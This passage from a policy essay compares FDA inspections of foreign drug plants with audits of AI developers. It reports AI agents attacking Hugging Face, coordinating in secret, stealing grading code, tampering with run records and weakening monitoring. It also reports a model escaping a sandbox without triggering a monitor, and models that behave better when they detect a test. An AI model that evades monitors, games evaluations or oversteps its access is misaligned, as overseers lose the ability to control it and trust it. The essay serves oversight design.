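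Registrations still go out of date. The Yangzhou company registered in 2016, and its entry changed to "out of business" in 2019. In 2023 its staff told the FDA that it was still operating but had no plans to supply the United States. In 2025 it registered again and was shipping within a month. During the first phase of the pilot in India, inspectors arrived unannounced at one plant and found that it had closed down.

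Plants early in the supply chain are harder to find. A factory may make a raw ingredient and sell it to a second foreign factory, which processes it and exports the result. If only the second factory registers, the FDA cannot see where the ingredient came from. In the heparin case, the contamination probably entered at such an early stage. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to make clear that the first factory must register too. In July 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to close what Hagstrom and Mizell (2026) describe as a loophole that lets foreign factories hide raw drug materials from oversight.

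Registration alone would not stop a supplier that lies. In September 2025 the FDA drew up a "green list" of plants that could ship the active ingredients of GLP-1 drugs, the class used for diabetes and weight loss. Harbin Jixianglong Biotech was on it. BioSpace's *FDA sends warning letter after Chinese supplier breaks GLP-1 import restrictions* reports that the company relabelled an ingredient it had bought from a plant not on the list. The paperwork alone would have pointed to an approved source, but the agency discovered the relabelling through an inspection that FDA's *Harbin Jixianglong Biotech Co., Ltd* (2026) dates to 3–7 November 2025.

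A regulator has fewer AI developers to find than drug plants. Only a small number of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and most of them advertise the results. The European Union's AI Act takes a first step towards a register by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training computation. But a developer's "site" is harder to define than a factory. The staff may work in one country and rent computers in another, so an auditor may need permission from two governments to see both. A company can also build its product on someone else's open-weight model without saying so, much as the Harbin company relabelled its ingredient.

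### Laws that reach AI developers abroad

The EU has the legal powers closest to the FDA's. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that withholds access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

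Neither article gives officials a right to enter the developer's offices. This matters less than it would for a drug plant, because much of what an auditor needs is on a computer. But the Commission still depends on the developer to hand over complete records, and has no inspector in the building to notice what is missing.

The Act also requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, who must cooperate with the authorities. Foreign drug plants must name an agent in the US for similar reasons. The Yangzhou company's agent asked for more time and then stopped replying, so a local representative may do little more than receive regulators' letters.

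The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little record to judge them by. An older European law offers a better test. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. As in the Yangzhou case, a regulator asked for information, was refused and restricted the company's access to its market. The Italian authority acted much faster, but it did not get the information.

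American states have asked for less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It does not give officials the right to test a model or enter an office. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a foreign company that earns little because it gives its models away could escape them, however capable the models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, but it too relies mainly on what companies disclose.

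The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a system commercially until they complied. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill. Any such law would also have to comply with American trade agreements, some of which restrict demands for source code.

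A foreign developer might comply with European demands but resist American ones. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, already helps run the voluntary American testing scheme, so a Chinese company could reasonably fear that anything it sent for a safety review would reach American intelligence agencies. The FDA also handles trade secrets, which federal law forbids its staff to disclose, but few governments regard drug formulas as intelligence targets.

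### Developers with no sales to lose

All these laws weaken when a developer has no sales to lose, which makes r zero in the inequality above. A Chinese company might publish an open-weight model without charging for it, or keep its best model for itself and its government. Fines would be hard to collect from such a company, and a ban would do it little harm.

Such a company still has to buy large numbers of specialised chips to train an advanced model, and American companies design the best of them. The US Commerce Department already sends officials abroad to check that buyers use controlled goods as they promised. In October 2022 it announced that a foreign company could lose access to American technology if its government prevented such a check for 60 days, and face heavier restrictions after another 60. China had long been slow to allow these checks, but by December it had allowed enough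 for the department to remove about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers.

That episode suggests that a government will sometimes admit foreign officials when its companies' supplies are at stake. But the officials were only checking where goods had gone, and a condition that opened a developer's safety records would require much more access. China would also have less reason to accept such a condition as it made better chips of its own.

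A government may forbid cooperation with foreign auditors if it considers a developer strategically important. China could do so under its data and espionage laws. The United States has also restricted foreign access, using export controls in 2026 to keep foreigners away from Anthropic's most capable models. A European or Chinese auditor who wanted to examine the weights of such a model might need the US government's permission as well as Anthropic's.

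In that situation, access has to come from an agreement between governments. The United States and China have started to talk but have not announced such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Each government decides what to report through that channel. At a second meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

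Rival countries have let each other inspect sites more sensitive than an AI laboratory. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year at nuclear weapons sites. Each side accepted inspectors because it wanted to send its own, not because it depended on the other's market. An agreement on AI would run the same risk as New START, whose inspections ended when relations collapsed. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022 after a pause for the pandemic, and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year.

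### Harm before a product goes on sale

The FDA can wait for a company to seek American customers because a medicine does little harm to Americans until somebody ships it to them. An AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, so a regulator that relies on access to the market may be too late by the time the developer asks to sell anything.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 makes the objection hard to dismiss. The company was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'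 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

No customer had to buy or use anything for this to happen. Hugging Face was a bystander, and the bystander could as easily have been a company in a country where OpenAI did no business.

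METR, an independent evaluator, has no legal power to enter a company or demand its files. It needed records of the evaluation to count the agents involved and study their reasoning and messages. Outsiders could not get these records through OpenAI's public service, so METR depended on cooperation, as Baxter's auditors did at the heparin plant. The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a great deal about such an incident within weeks if the developer is willing, but it doesn't show what they could learn without that cooperation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). A lawsuit lets the state seek documents through the courts, but only after the damage is done, and a foreign developer with no presence in California would be much harder to reach.

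A state's best answer to the objection is to attach its condition to the company as a whole. When the Yangzhou company ignored the FDA's letters, the agency blocked every drug the company made. A law could likewise require any developer that sells AI services in a country to give auditors access to its unreleased models and the computers it tests them on. OpenAI has customers almost everywhere and would lose a lot of business by refusing. Companies similarly consent to the FDA's preapproval inspections because they hope to sell the new drug.

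Early access is also practical. Since 2024, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested American companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. An auditor who visited before a dangerous evaluation could check whether the agents were cut off from one another and from the internet. Such a check might have exposed the weakness at OpenAI, though an auditor could have missed it.

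Existing law covers this stage only in part. California receives summaries of risks from internal use but cannot send anyone to verify them. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, and its preamble suggests that it may not cover a model used purely for internal processes. A legislature could extend either law to unreleased models. It would also need a faster procedure than the FDA's, because a developer could train and test a new model in the months the agency spent waiting for the Yangzhou company to reply.

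Foreign regulators can't use market access as leverage over a developer that neither sells abroad nor plans to. Its home government would have to audit the developer itself or agree to let foreign inspectors in. Until then, foreign regulators can examine only what the developer chooses to publish.

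## Advance notice and surprise inspections of drug plants

Once a foreign plant agrees to admit FDA inspectors, what they see depends partly on how long its managers have had to prepare. For decades, the FDA usually gave foreign plants weeks or months of notice, while it inspected American plants unannounced. The agency has tried surprise inspections abroad twice, in India in 2014–15 and in India and China since 2022, and in 2025 it set out to conduct many more. It has not yet published a comparison of what its inspectors find with and without notice.

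### Why foreign plants get a warning

No law requires the FDA to give foreign plants advance notice of inspections, as its officials acknowledged to GAO in 2019. Its habit of doing so comes from the way the agency grew. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, told a U.S. congressional hearing in December 2019 that the inspectorate used to be organised into American districts, whose staff volunteered for trips abroad. An inspector who finds a plant in New Jersey closed can return another day, but one who has flown to the middle of China may have nothing to inspect until the next stop on the trip.

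Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, writes that the main purpose of notice is to make sure the right records and staff are available. Her other reasons are visas, travel, site access, interpreters, the inspectors' safety and the high cost of working abroad. Inspectors who specialise in foreign work typically travel for three weeks and visit two or three plants, so one closed plant can waste a third of the trip or more.

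The length of the warning depended on who was coming. The table gives the FDA's estimates for fiscal 2018, as GAO reported them.

| Where the inspectors worked | Usual notice | Share of inspections they took part in |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's China office | 5 business days for routine visits, none for for-cause visits | 27% in China |
| FDA's India office | 3 to 5 days, sometimes 30 minutes | 10% in India |
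| United States | About 12 weeks | 75% in China, 90% in India, 100% elsewhere |

Some teams combined staff from two offices, so the shares for China add up to more than 100%.

The FDA could offer only estimates because it did not record whether it had announced a foreign inspection. It added a field for this to its database in June 2020. The field was of little use at first, because from July 2020 the agency announced every inspection, including those in the United States, to protect people from COVID-19.

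### What a plant can change before inspectors arrive

In 12 weeks a plant can clean its production areas, repair what is visibly broken and write procedures it should already have had. Managers can choose who will be on shift and rehearse answers to inspectors' questions. They can also fill gaps in paper records, because a cleaning log filled in weeks late looks much like one filled in on time.

GAO interviewed 18 FDA investigators who worked abroad, and 14 saw drawbacks in giving plants notice, mainly that plants could fix problems before the visit. Fixing the problems helps, but the plant may have shipped drugs for years before then, and the problems may return after the visit. If inspectors come every three years and give 12 weeks' notice, a plant can pass by complying with the rules about 8% of the time.

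Electronic records are harder to clean up before an announced inspection. FDA rules require computer systems to keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted a record and when. Investigators told GAO that they could still find serious deficiencies on announced visits by checking these time stamps. But if a technician invents a test result and types it in on the right day, the log entry looks normal.

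A badly designed building is also hard to disguise. Inspectors reported that a company making penicillin and other drugs at a plant in Turkey had several times detected penicillin outside the penicillin area. Traces of penicillin in another medicine can kill a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The plant probably had weeks of warning, since the FDA has no inspectors living in Turkey, but a manufacturer can't easily move a production line in that time.

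A plant can destroy evidence much faster than it can fabricate it. GAO's Denigan-Macauley told the U.S. Congress about inspectors who gave a plant 30 minutes' notice and arrived to find staff disposing of bags of documents. The inspectors told them to stop, took photographs and went inside to show their credentials. When they came back a few minutes later, the bags were gone. Cutting the warning from 12 weeks to three days should therefore prevent a good deal of forgery, but will not stop a plant from throwing documents away.

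### The India programme of 2014–15

The best-known evidence for surprise visits comes from *Bottle of Lies*, a book by the journalist Katherine Eban that draws on about 20,000 internal FDA documents. In June 2013 the FDA chose Altaf Lal to head its India office, a month after Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to felonies over falsified data. Lal came to believe that the plants were staging their inspections. He reported to headquarters that some had instructed employees in internal memos to create false records before the FDA came.

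The companies also arranged the inspectors' travel. Hotel staff passed on the inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared the news in a WhatsApp group. Some companies took inspectors shopping, to play golf or to see the Taj Mahal. In December 2013 FDA headquarters approved Lal's plan to give short notice or none for every inspection in India. His colleague Atul Agrawal took over the travel arrangements through the US embassy, because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking information to the industry.

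Agrawal planned the first visit for a Monday in January 2014, at a Ranbaxy plant in northern India. The plant had been responsible for glass fragments in millions of tablets of a generic cholesterol drug. Fearing that the date had leaked, he booked flights outside the FDA's travel system and sent the two inspectors on Sunday morning instead. In the quality control laboratory they found dozens of workers preparing for the next day. The workers were backdating forms for training, cleaning and laboratory analysis, and a notebook on one desk listed the documents they needed to forge. As word spread that the visitors were from the FDA, people stuffed papers into drawers. The FDA sent the plant a warning letter and blocked its drugs.

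The date had evidently leaked, since the workers were getting ready for Monday. If the inspectors had kept to the plan, they would probably have seen a complete set of records. At another plant, inspectors under the programme found perfect paperwork for sterility tests of the air, water and surfaces, but no samples, because the laboratory had not tested anything.

Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in OAI, the FDA's most serious result, rose by almost 60% under the programme. In July 2015 the FDA ended the programme without explanation. Fourteen months later, officials told Indian regulators and executives in New Delhi that the FDA would again give advance notice of routine inspections. Eban points to a conflict within the agency, which was under political pressure to approve more cheap generic drugs while the public was angry about prices.

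FDA officials gave GAO a different explanation for not extending the initiative. They said it ran from January 2014 to August 2015 and cut notice to one business day or less. They did not extend it because it lacked a proper protocol and criteria for judging it, and because they wanted to analyse the data collected so far. The agency kept the initiative's practices of briefing inspectors on a plant before each visit and making travel arrangements without the plant's involvement. Plants may still have been involved in some travel arrangements, because in 2019 officials named help with travel as a reason for giving notice.

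The agency has also contradicted itself about whether it ever assessed the programme. A spokesperson told a journalist that it had ended the pilot after an evaluation. But in 2019 the FDA wrote to a House committee that nobody had completed a formal report or evaluation, as Representative Susan Brooks pointed out at that year's congressional hearing. The missing protocol is a fair reason to doubt the results, but the agency could have written one and continued instead of waiting seven years to try again.

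### What the 60% rise cannot show

A 60% rise would mean, for example, that the share of inspections ending in Official Action Indicated (OAI) went from 9% before the programme to 14.4% during it. Surprise could have caused the rise, but so could a change in which plants the inspectors visited.

Suppose that notice makes no difference at all. Suspicious plants fail 25% of the time and ordinary plants 5%, whether or not they know that inspectors are coming. If 20% of visits go to suspicious plants, the overall failure rate is

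0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 5% = 9%

Now suppose the India office gathers better local information and sends 47% of its visits to suspicious plants:

0.47 × 25% + 0.53 × 5% = 14.4%

The failure rate has risen by 60% although surprise contributed nothing.

Some evidence suggests that something like this happened, at least in part. Denigan-Macauley told the U.S. Congress that 15 of the India initiative's 16 unannounced inspections found serious problems, but that the FDA had picked firms it knew to be high risk. The agency made 318 inspections in India in fiscal 2014 and 2015, so these 16 were a small part of its work there, and Eban's percentage presumably covers many short-notice visits as well. Woodcock said at the hearing that the programme also gave inspectors detailed intelligence about each plant beforehand, so comparing its results with earlier ones was "a little bit apples and oranges".

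*Protecting American Health Security* (2024), by the majority staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, credited the India programme with exposing widespread misconduct. This seems right, since workers at the Ranbaxy plant were forging records regardless of how the FDA chose the plant, and a visit on the announced day would very likely have missed it. But the programme's results cannot be used to estimate how much more a surprise inspection would find at an ordinary plant.

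### The pilot since 2022

Congress set aside $3.5 million in the FDA's budget for fiscal 2021 for new pilots in India and China and told the agency to build on the work of 2014. This time the FDA planned a statistically rigorous comparison, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*. The pilot began in India in March 2022. It covers only plants that make drugs for people, and it compares two kinds of visit:

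- An unannounced inspection comes with 72 hours' notice or less, and sometimes with less than an hour.
- A preannounced inspection comes with at least eight weeks' notice.

The FDA plans about 250 inspections of each type across India and China. It sends two inspectors on every unannounced visit for their safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to have one. GAO found that by May 2024 the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced.

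According to Sweeney, a law passed in December 2022 requires the FDA to evaluate the number and type of violations, the costs and benefits of each kind of visit, and the obstacles to treating foreign and American plants alike. The FDA completed an internal evaluation of the first phase in India in April 2023 and gave it to GAO. GAO reported that inspectors twice found another country's regulator already at the plant, which caused no difficulty. It also reported that two inspections could not go ahead, one because the plant had closed and the other because the plant was under an import alert and said it was not ready. Both times, the inspectors went to a different plant the next day.

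Progress has since been slow. In October 2025 Sweeney said the pilot was about 61% complete and named staffing, logistics and cost as its main difficulties. Eglovitch reported that it was about 62% complete in March 2026. If the target is still 500 inspections, the agency had added roughly five in more than four months and had about 190 left. It has not published figures on whether the unannounced visits found more violations.

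### How much 500 inspections can reveal

Even a finished pilot may not show how the results of announced and surprise inspections differ, because serious results are fairly rare. GAO found that 8% of foreign inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2018 ended in "official action indicated" (OAI), so the FDA will learn little about the difference from most inspections of either kind.

Suppose that 9% of preannounced visits end in OAI and that surprise raises the share by 60%, to 14.4%. With 250 visits in each group, the FDA should expect about 22 or 23 OAI results from preannounced visits and 36 from unannounced ones, a gap of 13 or 14. The actual gap could be larger or smaller by chance. Statisticians usually accept a difference as real only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which here requires a gap of more than about 14. The expected gap is close to that threshold,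 so the pilot would detect the difference only about half the time.

The table gives the chance of detection under other assumptions, always with a true rise of 60%.

| OAI share, preannounced | OAI share, unannounced | Visits in each group | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 14.4% | 155 (62% of the plan) | 31% |
| 9% | 14.4% | 250 (the plan) | 47% |
| 9% | 14.4% | 555 | 80% |
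| 17% | 27.2% | 250 | 79% |

Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which would take about 1,100 inspections at the lower failure rate. The last row uses the 17% failure rate that Woodcock gave for inspected firms in India in 2019, compared with 10% in China and 7% in the United States. If the plants in the pilot fail at that rate, 500 inspections are nearly enough to reach 80%.

The calculation assumes groups of equal size, but as of May 2024 the FDA had made 110 unannounced visits and only 32 preannounced ones. With so few preannounced visits, one or two plants that did badly by chance would change the comparison a great deal.

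The agency can do better by counting individual violations, as the law calls for, because two visits can end in the same classification even if one finds six problems and the other finds two. Two inspectors will probably notice more than one, so if the preannounced visits have only one inspector, the FDA could mistake the effect of the second inspector for the effect of surprise. It also needs similar plants in both groups, ideally by assigning them at random, or it will repeat the weakness of 2014.

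A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that notice is harmless, because officials would have a 50% chance of getting it even if surprise inspections raised serious findings by more than half.

### More surprise visits since 2025

In May 2025, after an executive order by President Trump, FDA leaders announced an expansion of unannounced inspections without waiting for the pilot's results. The expansion covers foreign plants that make food, essential medicines and other medical products. The agency argued that advance notice undermines "the integrity of the oversight process", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Food and Medical Facilities*. Makary also appealed to fairness, an argument that did not depend on the pilot's findings.

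Figures for the following year come from *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, which the agency published in August 2026. The figures cover inspections by the FDA's offices in India and China and do not separate drugs from other products. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Office and period | Inspections | Unannounced share | Unannounced inspections, approximately |
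|---|---|---|---|
| India, fiscal 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 |
| India, fiscal 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | 66 |
| China, fiscal 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 |
| China, fiscal 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | 70 |

The change in China is large by any measure. In India, the share of inspections that were unannounced nearly doubled, mainly because the office made far fewer announced visits. The number of surprise visits there had only just matched the previous year's when the officials wrote. RAPS reported that, over the full year, the two countries together had more unannounced drug inspections than in fiscal 2025.

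The total number of inspections seems to have fallen. The two offices made 331 in fiscal 2025 and 190 in the part of fiscal 2026 that the figures cover. If that part was ten months, the same pace would give about 228 for the full year, a drop of roughly 30%. Miller and Zeta do not explain the drop. Surprise inspections take more staff, which may be part of the reason, but vacancies or other work could also account for it.

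The expansion may also make the pilot harder to finish, because measuring the harm that warnings do requires preannounced visits for comparison. The India office had made only about 10 of those by August. Inspectors who travel from the United States could make the rest, but the agency would have to keep giving plants advance notice.

### The case for giving notice

Most people in this dispute agree that surprise visits are useful but disagree about their drawbacks. Of the 18 investigators whom GAO interviewed, 12 generally preferred surprise visits, and Woodcock told Congress that nobody at the FDA opposed them.

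The first drawback of surprise inspections is that inspectors may waste a trip. They learn most when they can watch production, and many plants make a given drug for the American market only at certain times. If the head of quality is on leave, nobody else may be able to explain a decision from two years ago. But the first phase of the pilot suggests that this risk is manageable in India, where inspectors who could not start work at one plant were at another a day later. That may be harder where plants are further apart.

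Advance notice is more clearly useful before a drug's approval. Three of the investigators GAO interviewed saw benefits in it, such as giving a plant time to gather the documents and staff needed for a preapproval inspection. The company wants that inspection to go ahead and has to show that it can make the product. A routine surveillance inspection is meant to show the FDA how the plant runs when no inspectors are there, and preparation defeats that purpose.

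Inspectors' safety is a serious concern. Denigan-Macauley told the U.S. Congress that staff at a Chinese plant had once held an inspector in a room because they did not believe she was an inspector. Representative Morgan Griffith, relying on an article in *Wired*, said the company was trying to intimidate her because the inspection was going badly. Chinese regulators intervened after about an hour. Advance notice might have prevented the confusion Denigan-Macauley described, but it would have done little to prevent the intimidation Griffith described. Sending a second visitor would have done little to prevent it either, because the inspector was not alone.

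Woodcock argued at the hearing that announced visits work well enough. She said that inspectors from the United States, on announced visits, had found 90% of the data fraud the agency had recently uncovered. Those inspectors also made about 90% of foreign inspections in fiscal 2018, which suggests that they found fraud about as often per visit as the agency's staff in China and India, who gave a few days' notice or none. But the two groups may have visited different kinds of plant, and the figure leaves out any fraud that plants managed to hide. Woodcock acknowledged that the agency did not know its error rate.

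The pandemic provides more evidence, though it is weak. A larger share of inspections ended in OAI while the FDA was announcing all of them, so inspectors can clearly find serious problems at plants that expect them. But the mix had shifted towards for-cause visits, and the number of OAI results did not go up, according to GAO. The data also don't show what the same inspectors would have found on unannounced visits.

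The strongest objection concerns the visits that the FDA gives up. Woodcock pointed out that an agency that sends teams of two, with the same staff, makes half as many inspections. In the deterrence condition from earlier, surprise raises d, the chance that inspectors find a violation, but sending them in pairs lowers q, the chance that they come at all. Take the hypothetical plant that stands to lose $20 million:

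- With notice and single inspectors, the expected yearly loss is 1/3 × 0.3 × $20 million = $2 million.
- With surprise and pairs, it is 1/6 × 0.6 × $20 million = $2 million.

Surprise doubles the chance of detection, but inspecting in pairs halves the number of visits, so the plant has no more reason to comply than before. If surprise raises detection by only 60%, which is a generous reading of Eban's figure, the FDA can lose up to 37.5% of its visits before deterrence becomes weaker than it was with notice. The apparent drop of about 30% in the Indian and Chinese offices is uncomfortably close to that limit.

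The sum leaves out the deterrent effect of surprise inspections. A plant that can count on 12 weeks' warning can break the rules and tidy up when the letter comes, while one that might be inspected without warning has to keep its records every day or accept the risk, even in years when nobody visits. Two inspectors may also cover a large site more thoroughly than one, which would raise d further. Both effects favour surprise, but the FDA has not measured either.

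The FDA does not need one rule for all inspections. It already makes for-cause visits without warning, even abroad, and it could keep notice for preapproval inspections while ending it for routine ones. It could also have the embassy book the travel, as Agrawal did, so that arranging a visa and a hotel no longer requires telling the plant, but the need for a second inspector would be harder to avoid.

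## Advance notice in audits of AI developers

The FDA decides when to visit a drug plant, even if it tells the plant weeks ahead. Outside testers of AI models mostly come by invitation, so the developer helps choose the date. How much this matters depends on what the developer could change beforehand. Most of what an auditor examines is computer files, which a developer can rewrite much faster than a drug company can move a production line. But the developer can also protect files against rewriting in ways that aren't possible with a paper cleaning log.

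### What a developer could prepare

Written policies are the easiest evidence to prepare once an audit is announced. Foreign drug plants have often had 12 weeks' notice, and in that time a developer could write a complete safety framework and hold a meeting to approve it. If the company publishes its framework, outsiders have dated copies of each version. Internal procedures have no such outside record, though software that records every edit helps. An auditor learns more by picking one past decision, such as the release of a model a year ago, and asking for the messages, test results and approvals from that week than by reading policies. To fake a careful decision afterward, the company would have to forge documents in many people's names.

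A developer can improve its test reports nearly as easily, by rerunning a test with different settings until the result looks better or by leaving out a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits, points out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A report can also mislead by accident. Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on 7 April and amended it three days later to make clear that its staff had tried to defeat one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system. An auditor with the raw results could have caught the unclear wording. Tests also use computing time, so a list of every job on the company's machines would reveal unreported tests, as long as the testing team cannot edit the list.

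A developer can easily swap the model, submitting a cautious version for testing and releasing a less cautious one. It can also create a gap between the tested and released versions unintentionally, by continuing to train the model while outsiders test it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) first reviewed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* notes a substantial gap between that version's abilities and the final one's. In May 2026 the institute reported on a newer version, using two simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. The newer version completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second network before, so anyone relying on the earlier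 review would have underestimated the model.

A cryptographic fingerprint can show whether two sets of files are identical. To make one, a standard program turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The auditor records the fingerprint of the tested model and later compares it with that of the model serving customers.

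The auditor has to compute both fingerprints or watch the company do it, because the company could otherwise resend the old one. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change was important. Developers often compress a model before selling access to it, which alters the fingerprint. The fingerprint also covers only the weights, not the filters and instructions around the model. The auditor can partly make up for these limits by asking the tested model and the public service the same few hundred questions and comparing the answers.

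Auditors see a company's monitoring and staffing during their visit, so the company has an incentive to make both look good. Developers use software, often another AI model, to watch their AI agents and raise an alert when something looks wrong. For the week of an audit, a company could switch the monitor on everywhere and borrow engineers from other teams to answer the alerts. It would be harder to hide what happened during the rest of the year, because the system can record when each alert arrived and when somebody dealt with it. If alerts normally wait four days but staff cleared them in ten minutes during the audit, the auditor will notice. The auditor could also trigger harmless false alarms on random dates and time the response.

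The monitor may miss things even if it runs all year. UK AISI tried to measure this by asking models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor in the test saw the models' actions but not their written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That is about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. An auditor therefore has to test the monitor as well as check that it is on.

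Access logs record who opened, copied or changed the weights and other sensitive files. A company could delete embarrassing entries before a visit unless the log makes deletions visible. One way to do that is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the match with the next. A company that controls the whole log could recompute all the later fingerprints, so it should also send the newest one to the auditor every day. The auditor can then detect any later change to the entries that fingerprint covers. As with audit trails in drug laboratories, someone can still write a false entry at the time or leave one out.

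Unlike drug manufacturers, AI developers also have to protect their records from their own products. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. The evaluator METR found no evidence that agents had succeeded in altering their recorded reasoning.

Training and computing records are probably the hardest to fake, because they have to agree with one another and with other companies' bills. An auditor can check the total with simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 30 days at 40% of capacity:

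10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^25 operations

A chip supplier's invoices and an electricity bill might show that a company ran about 10^25 operations, which is roughly the EU's threshold for notification. If the company's training records account for only 6 × 10^24, it has to explain the other 40%. It may have run failed experiments or served customers, but it may also have trained a model that it did not mention. Twelve weeks' notice would not change the invoices or the bill, because the company does not control them. They show how much computing took place, but they are much weaker evidence of what data went into the model.

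### A product that can recognise a test

A tablet dissolves at the same speed whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Arriving unannounced doesn't help the auditor with this problem, because the clues are in the test itself, such as the wording of a task or an unusually tidy computer system.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it, and the figure doesn't show how often the model would have acted differently if it hadn't considered it.

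Anthropic's measurements, published in November 2026, bear more directly on that question. The company ran an automated audit of its models' behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal activity linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

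These figures appear in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because awareness might have led the model to refuse when it otherwise would not have, or to take a risk on the assumption that nobody real could get hurt. An auditor would draw opposite conclusions from these two cases.

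Test awareness was rare not long ago. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, put it at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Those figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96%. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near American levels within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%. American and European auditors would face the same difficulty with Chinese developers as with American ones.

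### What test awareness implies about behaviour in use

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change what they tell the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. With an extra line at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. An auditor whose test was as easy to recognise would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task almost fivefold. The experiment used only one task, however, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

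OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models handled these situations worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one. peralice's extra line also included what the benchmark measured, so this finding fits the Fable result better than it first appears.

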